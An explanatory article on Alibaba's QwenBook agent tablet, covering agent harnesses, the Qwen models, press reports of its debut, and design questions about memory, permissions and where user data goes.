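# QwenBook, Alibaba's tablet-like computer for AI agents

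## What QwenBook is and the ideas behind it

QwenBook, which Alibaba writes as "Qwen Book", is a tablet computer with a detachable keyboard. Alibaba, a Chinese internet company, wants an AI system to do much of the user's office work on it. The Wuying team at Alibaba's cloud-computing arm, Alibaba Cloud, is developing it. The team is designing both the product and the hardware itself, according to TechNode's *Alibaba reportedly testing QwenBook as a tablet-like agent computer* (2026), which relays Chinese press reports. Visitors to Alibaba's Apsara Conference (Yunqi in Chinese) in Hangzhou saw an early prototype in September 2026, and the finished product is due at the end of the year at the earliest. By Alibaba's description, in Caixin's *阿里发布智能体电脑等多款产品 发力基建与应用落地* (2026), the keyboard attaches by magnets and has a key that opens the AI from anywhere in the system. The stylus recognizes speech,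 and a small second screen shows a task's progress while the machine is closed.

QwenBook's software distinguishes it from other tablets with keyboards. Alibaba describes the software using a few terms that need explaining first.

### Agents and harnesses

A chatbot answers a question with text, while an agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Huxiu's *豆包做手机、阿里造平板* (2026) points out that this difference matters for hardware, because a web page is enough for a chatbot but an agent needs to change files, see the screen and work across apps.

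Suppose a user wants last month's sales figures put in a table and emailed to a colleague. The agent first reads the current state, which includes the request, the names of the files in a folder, and whatever is open on the screen. It then chooses an action, such as opening a spreadsheet, carries it out, and checks the result. If the spreadsheet covers the wrong month, that fact becomes part of the state and the agent chooses again. The loop repeats until the agent has sent the email or needs to ask for help.

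The language model in this loop only produces text. Alibaba Cloud's developer guide *什么是Function Calling* describes how a program uses that text to run tools. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either an ordinary answer or a short structured message that names a tool and its input values. The program runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. In the guide's example, the model then writes its answer and the exchange ends, but an agent may repeat the cycle dozens of times.

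Long tasks are hard because the chance of error compounds with each step. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, and the agent never notices a mistake, a thirty-step task succeeds about 55% of the time (0.98^30). If the agent catches and repairs half of its mistakes, the failure rate per step drops to 1% and the task succeeds about 74% of the time. Much of an agent's value therefore comes from checking its work.

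Developers call the software around the model a harness. It gives the model tools, memory, permissions and a place to run. Because the harness carries out actions such as opening files and sending email, it is also the natural place to limit them. For example, a harness can require the user's approval before sending any email, regardless of what the model has written, provided the agent has no other way to send email.

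The model and the harness are separate enough that one can change without the other. 赵's *阿里云WAIC论坛* quotes Mark Collier, executive director of the PyTorch Foundation, at a 2026 Alibaba Cloud forum. Collier called the model the agent's brain but no longer the only core, and argued that companies will use several models and should keep their agents independent of any one of them. The QwenBook prototype already works with two cloud models, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-Flash, according to TechNode. If the harness keeps the record of a task, a cheaper model can take over the easy steps without the user having to explain everything again. Alibaba calls its own design "OS as Harness", meaning that the operating system itself does the harness's job.

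All this looping costs money because models process text in fragments called tokens, and providers bill by the token. In the simplest harness, each call sends the whole conversation so far. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30), or 930,000 tokens, over thirty steps, compared with 2,000 for a single question. Providers can store text they have already processed, and a harness can summarize old steps, so real bills grow more slowly. Still, the cost can add up, and Caixin reported that token use was among the things visitors to the QwenBook stand asked about.

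### Working the screen or calling a command

An agent can operate an app in two ways. A graphical user interface (GUI) agent reads the screen and clicks, types and swipes as a person would. The harness takes a screenshot, the model locates the right button, the harness simulates a tap there, and a new screenshot shows the result. This requires a model that understands images. In 2025, Alibaba released such a model, Qwen3-VL, which can control phones and PCs, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Yunqi Conference marks first major AI showcase, stock rallies*.

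The other way is to skip the screen. The app offers a named command with defined inputs, such as "create event, Tuesday, 3 p.m.", and returns a result that the model can read directly. Standards for this include the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which describes tools to a model in a uniform way, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent hand work to another. QwenBook has its own command interface, OS CLI, through which the agent is supposed to find and call apps, cloud services and attached hardware.

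Commands are faster and less fragile. A GUI agent can make mistakes when a menu is redesigned, and every tap requires another screenshot and another call to the model. But somebody has to write each command. ifanr's *阿里、谷歌同时重做电脑，智能体PC真要来了* (2026) notes that other companies' apps will need adapting before QwenBook's agent can use them. A GUI agent can in principle use any app with a screen, without such work from the app's maker.

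An agent that works by tapping an app's screens still needs the app maker's tolerance. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a preview of a phone assistant under its Doubao brand that worked by simulating taps. When told to buy something on the shopping app Taobao, the assistant would open the app, pick a product and press the payment button, so the user only had to enter the password. Several large apps soon restricted it, including the payment service Alipay, according to Huxiu. Yet ifanr lists Alipay's AI payment service among QwenBook's partners. So a company that restricts agents from tapping its screens may still be willing to provide commands for them, on terms it has agreed to. The number of companies willing to write commands therefore matters at least as much for QwenBook as the quality of the model.

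### Cloud computers and the Wuying team

A cloud computer is a desktop that runs in a data center and appears on the user's device. The device sends keystrokes and pointer movements over the network and receives video of the desktop. Because programs and files stay in the data center, a weak device can display the desktop of a powerful computer, and documents can survive the loss of a laptop, but the user can do almost nothing without a connection.

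Wuying, which translates roughly as "shadowless", began as a product of this kind. Alibaba Cloud introduced it at the Apsara Conference in September 2020, along with a palm-sized box that did little computing of its own. The user plugged a screen and a keyboard into the box, and the desktop ran in Alibaba's data center. Alibaba Cloud later sold these desktops to companies as a service. In 2025 the team began to serve agents as well as people with AgentBay, which gives an agent a browser, desktop or phone in the cloud to work in.

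Both TechNode and Huxiu report that the team is bringing its cloud-computer technology into QwenBook, and some of it fits well. A cloud desktop has to keep a session running after the user's device disconnects and restore it in the same state on another device. Alibaba wants much the same from QwenBook's agent. As ifanr describes the design, a task continues while the user switches to another app, the system stays responsive with the screen off, and the user can follow the task or take it over from a phone. *阿里云首款智能体电脑Qwen Book亮相* (2026), a short news item from Sina, mentions a workspace that runs heavy tasks around the clock. That kind of work suits a data center better than a thin, battery-powered tablet. Cloud computers are also among the resources the agent can call through OS CLI.

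Cloud providers can also apply their experience of isolating machines to agents, since they already have to stop one customer's desktop from reaching another's. An agent that runs in a separate machine can do less damage to the user's own files when it goes wrong, though how much less depends on what the user has connected to that machine.

However, the team faces a problem with QwenBook that a cloud desktop avoids. A cloud desktop does nearly all its work in the data center, but QwenBook also has a small model on the tablet. For each request, the system has to determine whether the small model is good enough, which of the user's data may leave the tablet if it isn't, and what happens to a half-finished task if the connection drops. The team understands the connection well after six years of streaming desktops over a network, but that experience offers much less guidance on how to judge which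 requests are easy.

### The Qwen models, large and small

Qwen is Alibaba's family of AI models. It began as a set of language models and now includes models for images, speech and code. Alibaba has released many of them openly, so anyone can download and run them. In 2023, for example, Alibaba Cloud released Qwen-7B free, including for commercial use. Alibaba Cloud now counts more than 325 open models and over 200,000 variants made by other developers. The company also sells access to several grades of model through its cloud service, including Max, the most capable line, and Flash, the light, quick one.

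Alibaba has turned towards agents with its recent models. Alibaba (2026) presented Qwen3.7-Max, launched in May 2026, as a model for long, multi-step work rather than single replies. Its successor, Qwen3.8-Max, followed in August and has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026). Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size. Qwen 4 was in training by September, and Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* mentions a future model with 10 trillion parameters.

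The model inside the QwenBook prototype has 4 billion parameters, one six-hundredth as many as Qwen3.8-Max. It is small enough to run on the device without a network connection. ifanr reports that it handles some simple tasks offline and that harder ones can go to the two cloud models.

Memory explains the gap. At 16 bits per parameter, a common precision, 4 billion parameters take up 8 gigabytes. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits lowers the model's quality somewhat but shrinks the model to 2 gigabytes, which a tablet can spare. Rounded the same way, Qwen3.8-Max would still take up 1,200 gigabytes. Even for the early Qwen-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, Alibaba Cloud's setup instructions called for a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

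Speed also depends on memory. A typical model reads nearly all of its parameters to produce each token. If a device's memory delivers 100 gigabytes per second, a 2-gigabyte model can generate at most about 50 tokens per second for a single user, however fast the processor. QwenBook's limit is unknown because, as ifanr noted, Alibaba had not published the small model's precision or the tablet's memory and processor at the time of the conference.

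### The earlier "AI PC"

Computer makers had been selling "AI PCs" for about two years before QwenBook appeared. According to ifanr, an AI PC is usually an ordinary computer with an added neural processing unit (NPU) and a chat assistant that the user can call up at any time. An NPU runs neural network calculations using little power. Microsoft's Copilot+ PC program of 2024 required an NPU capable of at least 40 trillion operations per second.

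These machines could blur a video background or transcribe speech without draining the battery, but the assistant usually ran in its own window. A user who wanted help with a document had to copy the text into that window and copy the answer back. In agent terms, the machine had a model and a chip to run it on, but not much of a harness. QwenBook's designers start with the harness. They plan for the user to circle a paragraph with the stylus, when the system already has a record of the document and project it belongs to.

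Whether that takes a new device is debatable. Huxiu argues that it does, since only control of the system gives an agent the access it needs. The argument is strong for phones, whose operating systems wall each app off from the others, but weaker for PCs, where an installed program can read files and, with the user's permission, view the screen. Alibaba already offers such a program, QoderWork, a desktop agent for multi-step work on the computer a user already owns. Tech Edition's *Alibaba Cloud builds out Qwen for enterprise AI agents* mentions it among the tools in a Singapore training program. However, an installed program cannot easily change how the whole system remembers past work, or keep a task going when the computer sleeps.

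Alibaba also has commercial reasons to want a device. Chatbots have been expensive to run. Huxiu cites an estimate by the Chinese outlet LatePost that in the first half of 2026 Doubao earned less than 1 million yuan a day against costs in the tens of millions. Agents that finish work may be easier to charge for, and a company that makes the device decides which agent its owner uses first. The device also fits a larger ambition. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the 2025 Apsara Conference that large models would be the next operating system and the AI cloud the next computer, according to a summary of his speech in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. QwenBook passes its harder work to Alibaba's data centers. Huxiu objects that buyers keep most of their data in other companies' apps. Alibaba's own tools may not be reason enough for them to pay for another machine.

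## What the press reported and what has happened since

Alibaba's plans for QwenBook became public through a single LatePost article. DoNews, a technology news site, repeated LatePost's account on 22 September 2026, and TechNode summarized the DoNews report in English the same day. Reporters saw the device themselves within about a day, so readers can now compare much of LatePost's account with what they found.

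### One report and its copies

The LatePost, DoNews and TechNode articles count as one report, because DoNews relied on LatePost and TechNode relied on DoNews. Suppose LatePost is four times as likely to publish a claim about an unreleased product when the claim is true as when it is false. For a reader who starts at even odds, LatePost's article raises the probability to 80%, and the two copies add nothing. Three outlets with separate sources, each as reliable as LatePost, would raise it to about 98%, because the odds multiply to 64 to 1. The factor of four is only an illustration, but any factor above one produces a similar gap.

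Huxiu published an essay on 23 September that cites LatePost directly. Its list of planned apps matches the one that reached TechNode through DoNews, so the copying and translation probably didn't change LatePost's list. DoNews expected a release at the end of the year or early the following year, while TechNode warned that the full product might not arrive until then.

DoNews began its headline with 消息称, a stock phrase for news from unnamed sources, so LatePost's informant was probably someone close to the project. Such a person can know the plan well and still be wrong about the date, because plans change. LatePost correctly reported beforehand that Alibaba would show a demonstration version at the Apsara Conference. This makes it more likely that the informant had real access, though many people know about an exhibition stand in the last days before a conference.

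### The first showings

Accounts differ on the day and place of QwenBook's debut. Time zones explain part of the difference. The US chip company Qualcomm opened its Snapdragon Summit in Hawaii at 9 a.m. on 22 September, which was 3 a.m. on 23 September in Beijing. IT Home (IT之家), a technology site with reporters at the summit, wrote in *阿里千问平板 Qwen Book 现身 2026 骁龙峰会，定位原生 AI 智能体电脑* (2026) that Qualcomm showed QwenBook in a promotional video.

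DoNews' *高通在2026骁龙峰会展示阿里千问平板QwenBook* (2026) describes this as the first public showing, but it is weak as independent confirmation. DoNews posted it fifteen minutes after IT之家's article appeared on Sina. It gives the same pair of local times, and a notice under the text attributes the writing to an AI model. The headline of ITBear's *阿里千问平板Qwen Book现身2026骁龙峰会* (2026) matches the first half of IT之家's headline. ifanr published its own, longer article, which also places QwenBook at the summit on the first day.

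Caixin and Sina both date QwenBook's debut to 23 September, the second day of the Apsara Conference in Hangzhou, which ran from 22 to 24 September according to 智东西's *千问办公推出软硬“全家桶”* (2026). Sina's item was online by 11:19 on the morning of the 23rd. Huxiu mentions the conference's opening on 22 September and the showing of QwenBook in one sentence, which reads as though both happened that day. 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026), a long round-up of the opening day, covers Alibaba's chips, models and a new voice recorder, but not QwenBook. It also quotes Eddie Wu as saying that the defining product of the machine-intelligence era had not yet appeared.

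The QwenBook therefore probably appeared first in the video in Hawaii, at around 3 a.m. Beijing time on 23 September, and then at the stand in Hangzhou later that morning. It may have been visible in Hangzhou earlier, since 北京商报 reported that visitors were already trying other devices in the exhibition area on 22 September.

Readers who see some of the Chinese headlines in literal translation might wrongly conclude that Alibaba began selling QwenBook in September. Caixin's headline uses the verb 发布, which can mean either "announce" or "release". Huxiu's link-preview title uses the same verb, although the essay itself describes QwenBook as still in development.

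### What has held up

Caixin's reporter visited the stand in Hangzhou, and ifanr based part of its description on the prototype on display, so their accounts provide some evidence independent of LatePost.

| LatePost's claim, as TechNode relayed it | Later evidence | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Wuying team defines the product and hardware itself | Caixin and Sina call it an Alibaba Cloud product | Alibaba Cloud's role confirmed; in-house hardware open |
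| An early prototype for office work | ifanr calls it an early form; Sina mentions office work and daily life | Confirmed; the purpose may have widened |
| Connection to Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-Flash | ifanr lists both as the prototype's cloud models | Confirmed for the prototype; open for the product |
| System apps for meeting transcription, wiki, smart folders, email, MyNote and MyZone | Caixin mentions a recording key on the keyboard | Open |
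| Work with Kingsoft to integrate WPS | ifanr reports WPS in the demonstration | Partnership confirmed; depth of integration open |
| A demonstration at the Apsara Conference | Caixin's reporter saw the stand | Confirmed |
| A full product in late 2026 or early 2027 | ifanr gives the end of the year as a tentative date | Open |

None of the later evidence contradicts LatePost's reporting outright. However, the confirmed claims are mostly about what already existed in September, and the claims still unconfirmed are about what a buyer would get.

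The claim about in-house hardware doesn't imply that Alibaba makes the chips or assembles the machine. A team can decide what a product is for, choose what goes into it and design the hardware while leaving both jobs to other companies. Huxiu says rich technology companies can fairly easily have contract manufacturers build devices from mature designs, and sees the support of app developers as the harder problem. According to another headline on ITBear's site, the QwenBook team has 150 people. TechNode, Huxiu and ifanr don't mention a number, so the figure is uncertain. If it is right, the team would have good reason to leave the word processor and spreadsheet to Kingsoft and concentrate on the parts that serve the agent.

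ifanr names three apps in the Hangzhou demonstration: Alibaba's workplace messaging app DingTalk, Alibaba's cloud drive, and WPS, an office suite widely used in China. WPS, made by Kingsoft, is the only one from outside Alibaba. Its presence shows that it runs on the prototype, but not that it is integrated with the agent. An integrated agent could, for example, change one formula in a spreadsheet through a command and check the result without altering the rest of the file.

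The two cloud models may be out of date before anyone can buy a QwenBook. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November. According to DoNews's summary, it has the same 2.4 trillion parameters as Qwen3.8-Max but cuts the cost of a task by more than 60%. Because these models run in Alibaba's data centers, the company could switch QwenBook to Qwen4-Max without changing the tablet.

### The planned system apps

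The app list is the most specific part of LatePost's account and has the least support so far. Huxiu adds that meeting transcription would work system-wide, so presumably a user could record a conversation without opening a program first. It describes the email app as Alibaba's own, MyNote as a knowledge base, and MyZone as a tool for managing memory, which probably means the information the agent keeps about its user and past work. The wiki and smart folders would organize documents.

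Most of these apps collect or sort background material for the agent. Shu Junliang, a vice president of Qwen Office, Alibaba's AI office product, explained the reasoning to reporters after the conference, in an interview that 智东西 covered. Shu argued that even a model that accepts 1 million tokens at once cannot take in all the chat logs, documents, meeting notes and design drawings of one project. An hour of English speech is roughly 12,000 tokens, so about eighty hours of meetings would reach that limit without any documents. The software therefore has to find the small part of the material that is relevant to the task. Shu sees hardware as a way to gather more of this material and to call up the agent.

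Shu was talking about Qwen Office's own devices, but the same argument applies to QwenBook's apps. Alibaba already has some of the components. At the conference, Qwen Office launched the QwenNote A2, a recorder that transcribes speech and lets the user assign a task to an agent in one sentence. According to 北京商报, it is an upgrade of a recording card that DingTalk introduced in 2025. Qwen Office also launched Enterprise Context, which condenses a company's documents and conversations into a form that agents can search. The tea chain Guming uses it to give nearly ten thousand shop staff current instructions on matters such as new drinks and where to hang a poster.

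Transcription therefore looks like the easiest item on the list to deliver, though it is unclear whether the Wuying team will reuse Qwen Office's technology. The list may well change, because Alibaba would have DingTalk, Qwen Office and QwenBook all handling the same people's meetings and documents. Shu said that DingTalk and Qwen Office might eventually merge or might stay separate, depending on what customers want. After a decision like that, Alibaba could easily drop one of QwenBook's planned apps or replace it with another team's version.

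### Release date, price and availability

At the same conference, Alibaba priced the QwenNote A2 at 1,199 yuan and a desktop robot, Eva, at an introductory 899 yuan. TechNode, Huxiu and ifanr give no price for QwenBook and no terms for using its cloud models. Those terms could matter as much as the tablet's price, because an agent costs more the more its owner uses it.

Sina also reports that Alibaba plans to work with Omarchy, an open-source Linux desktop project, on a new desktop operating system for agents. TechNode's summary of LatePost does not mention this plan. Sina calls it joint exploration, which suggests the work is at an early stage, so it seems more likely to affect a later version of QwenBook than one due within months.

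There is little evidence about the QwenBook since September. DoNews keeps a running list of its stories about Qwen, and in a version that runs to 16 November, the latest QwenBook item is from 22 September. The list also includes the QwenNote A2, with its price, and an October item on a version of Qwen Office for online sellers that was still in development. Editors who followed those products would probably have covered a QwenBook launch too. But the list omits at least one DoNews item, on the Snapdragon Summit, and doesn't cover anything after mid-November.

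Judging by these reports, QwenBook was probably still unreleased in early December 2026. None of them mentions a launch, a price, pre-orders, a certification filing or a delay. If it did not launch that month, it would miss ifanr's tentative date but could still launch within LatePost's window, which runs into early 2027.

Certification records may be the earliest sign of a launch. A tablet with Wi-Fi needs radio type approval before it can be sold in China, and the regulator publishes its approvals. The entries often list a model number instead of a product name, so an entry could exist for some time before anyone connects it with QwenBook.

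## Alibaba's account of how it works

Alibaba's explanation of QwenBook has reached the public mainly through reporters at the Apsara Conference. ifanr relayed the company's description of each part of the design, while Caixin and Sina gave shorter versions. All of it is Alibaba's account of an unfinished product, and the demonstration in Hangzhou involved only a few apps.

On an ordinary computer, an agent is one program among many. It has to access other programs' contents from outside, may have no record of what the user did before opening it, and usually stops when the user closes it. Alibaba claims that under OS as Harness, the operating system will identify what the user is pointing at, keep a record of past work, supply tools, and give the agent its own place to run.

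An invented example shows how these parts would have to fit together. Lin, a project manager, records a one-hour meeting about a late delivery and wants four printed copies of a two-page report on the group's decisions by nine the next morning. The report has to be edited in WPS and laid out like last month's. Where Alibaba hasn't described a step, the example follows the way similar systems usually work.

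### Pointing at the screen

Alibaba claims that users will be able to point at something in a web page, file or app and the AI will understand it, so they won't need to take a screenshot, upload a file or explain the background. It says they could also give the agent a task by circling or writing. According to Caixin, the company calls this an "intent-native interaction system" (a rough translation).

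Suppose Lin circles four lines of the transcript, where the group agrees on a penalty, and writes "lead with this" beside them. The system has to turn the circle into something the agent can use. It could capture an image of the circled area and have a model read it. That works in any app, but the image doesn't show which file the lines come from or their position in the file. The agent then has to search for the passage, and may find the same words in two places.

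Alternatively, the system could get the text from the app. Apps already describe their contents to screen readers, the programs that read a display aloud to blind users. The description lists buttons and paragraphs with their positions on the screen, so the system could match the ink to the list and pass on the exact words. An app built to work with the system could also supply the file name and paragraph number, so that the agent could change only that paragraph. Alibaba's promise to do without screenshots suggests this method, although it may only mean that the user doesn't have to take them. A finished product would probably need both methods, because a scanned contract may be a single image to a screen reader.

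ifanr also describes the AI as actively reading what is on the screen. For Lin's privacy, it matters whether that happens only after a gesture or all the time. An agent that watches continuously could connect the meeting with a delivery Lin looked up that morning. It would also see any bank statement or private message that Lin opened in between. ifanr, Caixin and Sina don't report which of the two Alibaba intends.

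### The store of past work

Alibaba says the operating system will save projects, reference material, relationships between people and the user's past actions. A task could then continue across apps and over a long time. Lin's request depends on this saved material, because a model can't interpret "like last month's" without having seen last month's report.

A language model retains no information between calls, so the harness has to look up what is relevant and add it to the text it sends. A common method is to cut documents into passages and have a small model convert each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The harness converts the request in the same way and retrieves the passages with the closest lists. At 1,024 numbers per passage and two bytes per number, the lists for 100,000 passages take up only about 200 megabytes.

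Searching by similarity alone would not identify the report Lin wants, because it might return ten delivery reports, including drafts and other people's work. If the store's history of actions includes Lin printing one particular file after last month's meeting, the agent can pick that file. The agent could also use a record of who works with whom to identify which of three colleagues named Zhao was in the room.

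Alibaba's office software team takes the same view of stored context. 北京商报 reported that Chen Yusen, chief executive of Qwen Office, spent more than twenty minutes at the Apsara Conference explaining why companies' agents need it and describing the "digital employees" it makes possible. But Enterprise Context, the product Chen presented, serves whole companies, and it is unknown whether QwenBook will share its technology. Lin's meeting could end up in both a company's store and a personal one, but an employer decides what goes into the first, while a tablet's owner would expect to decide what goes into the second.

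Saving information also makes mistakes last longer. When a chatbot misreads a 5% penalty as 15%, the error often ends with the conversation, but if QwenBook's agent saves the wrong figure as a fact about the project, the error may also appear in next month's report. So the user needs a way to see and correct what the agent has saved.

Sina describes QwenBook as a computer that can keep evolving. At its most modest, this could mean that the store grows, which would make the agent better at Lin's work without any change to the model. The phrase might also refer to new tools or periodic model updates.

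### OS CLI

A command-line interface (CLI) lets a user control a computer by typing text instead of clicking. It suits language models well because they produce text. Alibaba claims that OS CLI will let the agent discover, call and combine the capabilities of apps, cloud services, cloud computers and external hardware such as printers and network storage.

Discovery matters because a model can use only the tools described in the text it receives. If QwenBook had 200 commands and each needed a description of 150 tokens, sending them all would add 30,000 tokens to every call, more than twice the length of Lin's meeting. The harness can avoid this by letting the agent search a short index first and load only the descriptions it needs. The agent combines commands by passing the result of one to the next. In Lin's task, it turns a recording into a transcript, turns the transcript into a WPS document,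 and sends the document to a printer.

Another Alibaba product suggests how tools might register themselves. Alibaba Cloud's *Use Model Studio CLI* documents a command-line tool built to give agents access to the company's AI services. The user first installs the program and then a set of "Skills", which describe what the program can do and go into each agent's own skills folder. The recommended shortcut is to tell an agent to read an installation page and follow its instructions. OS CLI may work differently, but it too will need a command that runs and a description that a model can read.

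ifanr reports only that outside apps must adapt before QwenBook's agent can use them. For similar interfaces, the work usually goes as follows. The app maker chooses which functions to expose, such as replacing a paragraph in a document. It lists the inputs, in this case the file, the paragraph and the new text, and describes in plain words when to use the command. It also writes error messages that a model can act on, such as "another user has this file open" instead of a numeric code. Finally, the app needs a way to check that the agent is acting for Lin and has no more access than Lin does.

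The partners ifanr lists are WPS, Alipay's AI payment service, Ugreen network storage, Deli printers, wireless microphones and a handwriting recognition service. The hardware is probably easier to integrate than the software. Operating systems can already queue a print job or open a file on network storage, so Alibaba could write one general command for each kind of device. A word processor has hundreds of functions of its own, and a payment service has to verify who is paying.

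The list includes no messaging app from outside Alibaba. If Lin's colleagues use WeChat, which belongs to Alibaba's competitor Tencent, the agent could prepare the report, but Lin might have to send it. Some app makers also bar agents from using their apps entirely.

For apps without commands, the agent could operate the screen instead. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes an Alibaba GUI agent that combines clicks and taps with typed commands and can issue several actions in one reply. Batching three steps per reply cuts a thirty-step task to ten calls and reduces its token use from 930,000 to 330,000. But the model can't see the result of one action in a batch before choosing the next, so batches suit predictable work such as filling in a form. Whether QwenBook will use this model is unknown.

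### Working while the user is away

Alibaba claims that the agent will have its own background environment that stays responsive even when the machine is asleep and lets the user step in from a phone.

Working around the clock is difficult with ordinary sleep, because the processor stops and the memory only holds its contents. Phones address this by waking briefly to receive messages. QwenBook could do the same while a data center does the heavy computing. If its battery held 40 watt-hours, a plausible size for a tablet, running a local model continuously at 10 watts would drain it in four hours, while waiting for messages at half a watt would take more than three days. Round-the-clock work on battery power is therefore realistic only if most of the computing happens elsewhere.

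Alibaba already has somewhere other than the tablet to run an agent. Alibaba Cloud's *Deploy OpenClaw (Clawdbot) on Elastic Desktop Service* explains how to run OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on one of Wuying's cloud desktops, which users can reach from Windows, macOS, Android or iOS. An agent on a machine that never sleeps and that users can check from a phone is close to what Alibaba promises for QwenBook. But the cloud desktop can only work on files it can reach. If Lin closes the tablet at six in the evening, the recording and last month's report must already be in the cloud, or the tablet must wake up to send them.

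When a user takes over a task on a second screen, the system has to prevent conflicting edits as well as display the task. If Lin opens the draft on a phone at eight and rewrites the heading while the agent is still editing, the agent may save its own version over Lin's unless the system pauses it. A standard remedy is to number each version of the file. Before saving, the agent checks whether the number has changed since it last read the file, and rereads the file if it has.

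Another familiar problem is that a lost connection can lead an agent to repeat a job. Suppose the printer receives Lin's request for four copies, but the network fails before the agent gets confirmation. The agent can't tell whether the job went through, and if it tries again, Lin may get eight copies. Developers deal with this by giving each job a unique identifier, so that the receiving device can ignore repeats. The same mistake with Alipay would be more serious, because the user would pay twice.

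The phone side may need little more than an app. Alibaba launched a separate platform for phone makers at the same conference. *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as covering everything from models optimized for phones to ready-made agents, with Honor as the first customer. That description doesn't connect the platform with QwenBook, and Lin could presumably check on a report without a new Honor phone.

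### The small model and the large ones

Alibaba's prototype splits AI processing between a local model with 4 billion parameters and the two Qwen3.8 models in the cloud. At the time of the conference, Alibaba had not disclosed the local model's version, speed or context length (how much text it can process at once).

The model's size is a design choice. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, runs a Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion parameters on a laptop. At 4 bits per parameter, a model that size needs 13.5 gigabytes of memory. A thin tablet has less room for memory than a laptop and is harder to cool, and it also has to leave memory for the user's apps.

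The small model's parameters, or weights, take up 8 gigabytes at 16 bits each or 2 gigabytes at 4 bits. In practice the 4-bit figure is slightly higher because the rounded numbers need scaling factors. If every 32 parameters share one 16-bit factor, that adds half a bit per parameter, for a total of 2.25 gigabytes.

The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. For each token, it stores numbers called keys and values so that it doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier text for every new word. Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025, has 36 layers and stores 2,048 of these numbers per token in each layer, or about 147 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. Lin's meeting, at roughly 12,000 tokens, would take up 1.8 gigabytes, nearly as much as the model itself. Newer Qwen designs store keys and values for every token in only about a quarter of their layers, which could bring the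 total below half a gigabyte.

Speech recognition usually needs a separate model, and the operating system and open apps may use another 4 gigabytes. With the older design, a tablet with 8 gigabytes of memory would have none left for Lin's task even with 4-bit weights, while one with 12 or 16 gigabytes would have ample room. At 16 bits, the weights alone would fill the 8-gigabyte tablet.

A tablet with enough memory could still write the draft fairly quickly. With Lin's meeting loaded, the model has to read almost 3.8 gigabytes per token. At a memory speed of 100 gigabytes per second, that limits it to about 26 tokens per second, compared with 50 if it read only the weights. Two pages are about 1,300 tokens, so writing them would take about 50 seconds, plus the time to read the transcript. The main reason to use the cloud here is that a small model is more likely to miss that the group reversed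 a decision in the last ten minutes.

The difference in computing effort is smaller than the difference in size. Metavert's *Alibaba (Qwen)* gives the flagship's full name as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. If the name follows the usual convention, the model has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses about 95 billion of them for each token. It would then have 600 times as many parameters as a 4-billion-parameter model that uses all of its own, but use only about 24 times as many for each token.

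Sending fewer requests to the data center would also save Alibaba money, because a request that the tablet handles itself costs the company almost nothing. 北京商报 reports figures from Liu Dayiheng, who leads Qwen's language-model project, comparing the first two months of Qwen3.8-Max with the previous model. Revenue from users grew 8.5 times and token use 12 times. If the two figures cover the same customers, revenue per token fell by more than a quarter.

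Alibaba has not explained how QwenBook will decide which model gets a request. It could follow fixed rules, such as keeping file searches local and sending long documents to the cloud. It could use a small classifier trained to predict which requests are hard. Or it could let the local model try first and pass the request on if the answer fails a check. In that case, the quality of the check would matter as much as that of the local model. Suppose the local model gets 80% of steps right, and the check catches nine out of ten of its mistakes without rejecting any good answers. Then only 18% of steps go to the cloud, but 2% go wrong unnoticed. Even if the cloud model never fails, a task that needs thirty correct steps succeeds only about 55% of the time.

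Some companies won't want their meetings to reach Alibaba's servers. Metavert notes that the weights of Qwen3.8-Max are available under a special license that allows commercial use, so a large organization could run the model on its own machines. Metavert found no downloadable weights for Flash. It is unknown whether QwenBook will let its owner choose a different server.

### Where data leaves and who approves

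The design involves many decisions about data over the course of Lin's task. The table lists the points where data is likely to leave the device and where a careful harness could pause to prompt the user.

| Step in Lin's task | What may leave the tablet | Where the system could ask Lin |
|---|---|---|
| Record and transcribe the meeting | The audio, if speech recognition runs in the cloud | Before recording, with a reminder to tell the others in the room |
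| Find last month's report | Nothing if the store is local; otherwise the request and the matching passages | When the agent first opens the project |
| Write the draft | The transcript, the old report and Lin's handwritten note | Before a confidential meeting goes to a cloud model |
| Edit in WPS | The document, if WPS saves it online | Before the agent overwrites an existing file |
| Print four copies | The document, to a printer on the office network or through an online print service | Before printing, with the printer's name and the number of pages |
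| Check progress from a phone | Status messages and perhaps a preview | When Lin first links the phone |

Offline transcription would protect Lin's colleagues much better, even if a cloud model still wrote the report. An hour of compressed speech is about 29 megabytes and contains everyone's voice. The transcript is a text file of perhaps 50 kilobytes, and the tablet could replace names before sending it.

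Asking for approval at every step would make background work impractical. If the agent needs permission at eleven at night to overwrite a file, the task stops until Lin checks a phone, and the copies may not be ready by nine. Lin could instead give the agent permission in advance to read this project's folder, create new files and use one printer, but not to send anything to other people. The harness could enforce those limits without asking Lin again.

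Granting permission for each app is not enough when an agent can combine commands. Lin may reasonably let the agent read the meeting store and send email, but together these permissions allow it to email the transcript to the supplier whose late delivery the group was discussing. This could happen through a simple misunderstanding, even if no attacker has planted hidden text. A harness can reduce the risk by tracking where information came from and asking for permission again before anything from a confidential source is sent out.

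Alibaba has published more about permissions for Agentic OS, a version of Alibaba Cloud's Linux operating system for running agents. Its listed security features include the signing of skills, which lets the system check who issued a skill and whether anyone has altered it since. A separate Alibaba Cloud guide to the system covers a "YOLO mode", a name that in coding agents usually means the agent acts without asking first. Programmers can often judge when this is safe, but an office worker asked to approve an unfamiliar command has little basis for deciding. QwenBook would need to describe the command's effect instead, for example "replace the report that Zhao edited yesterday".

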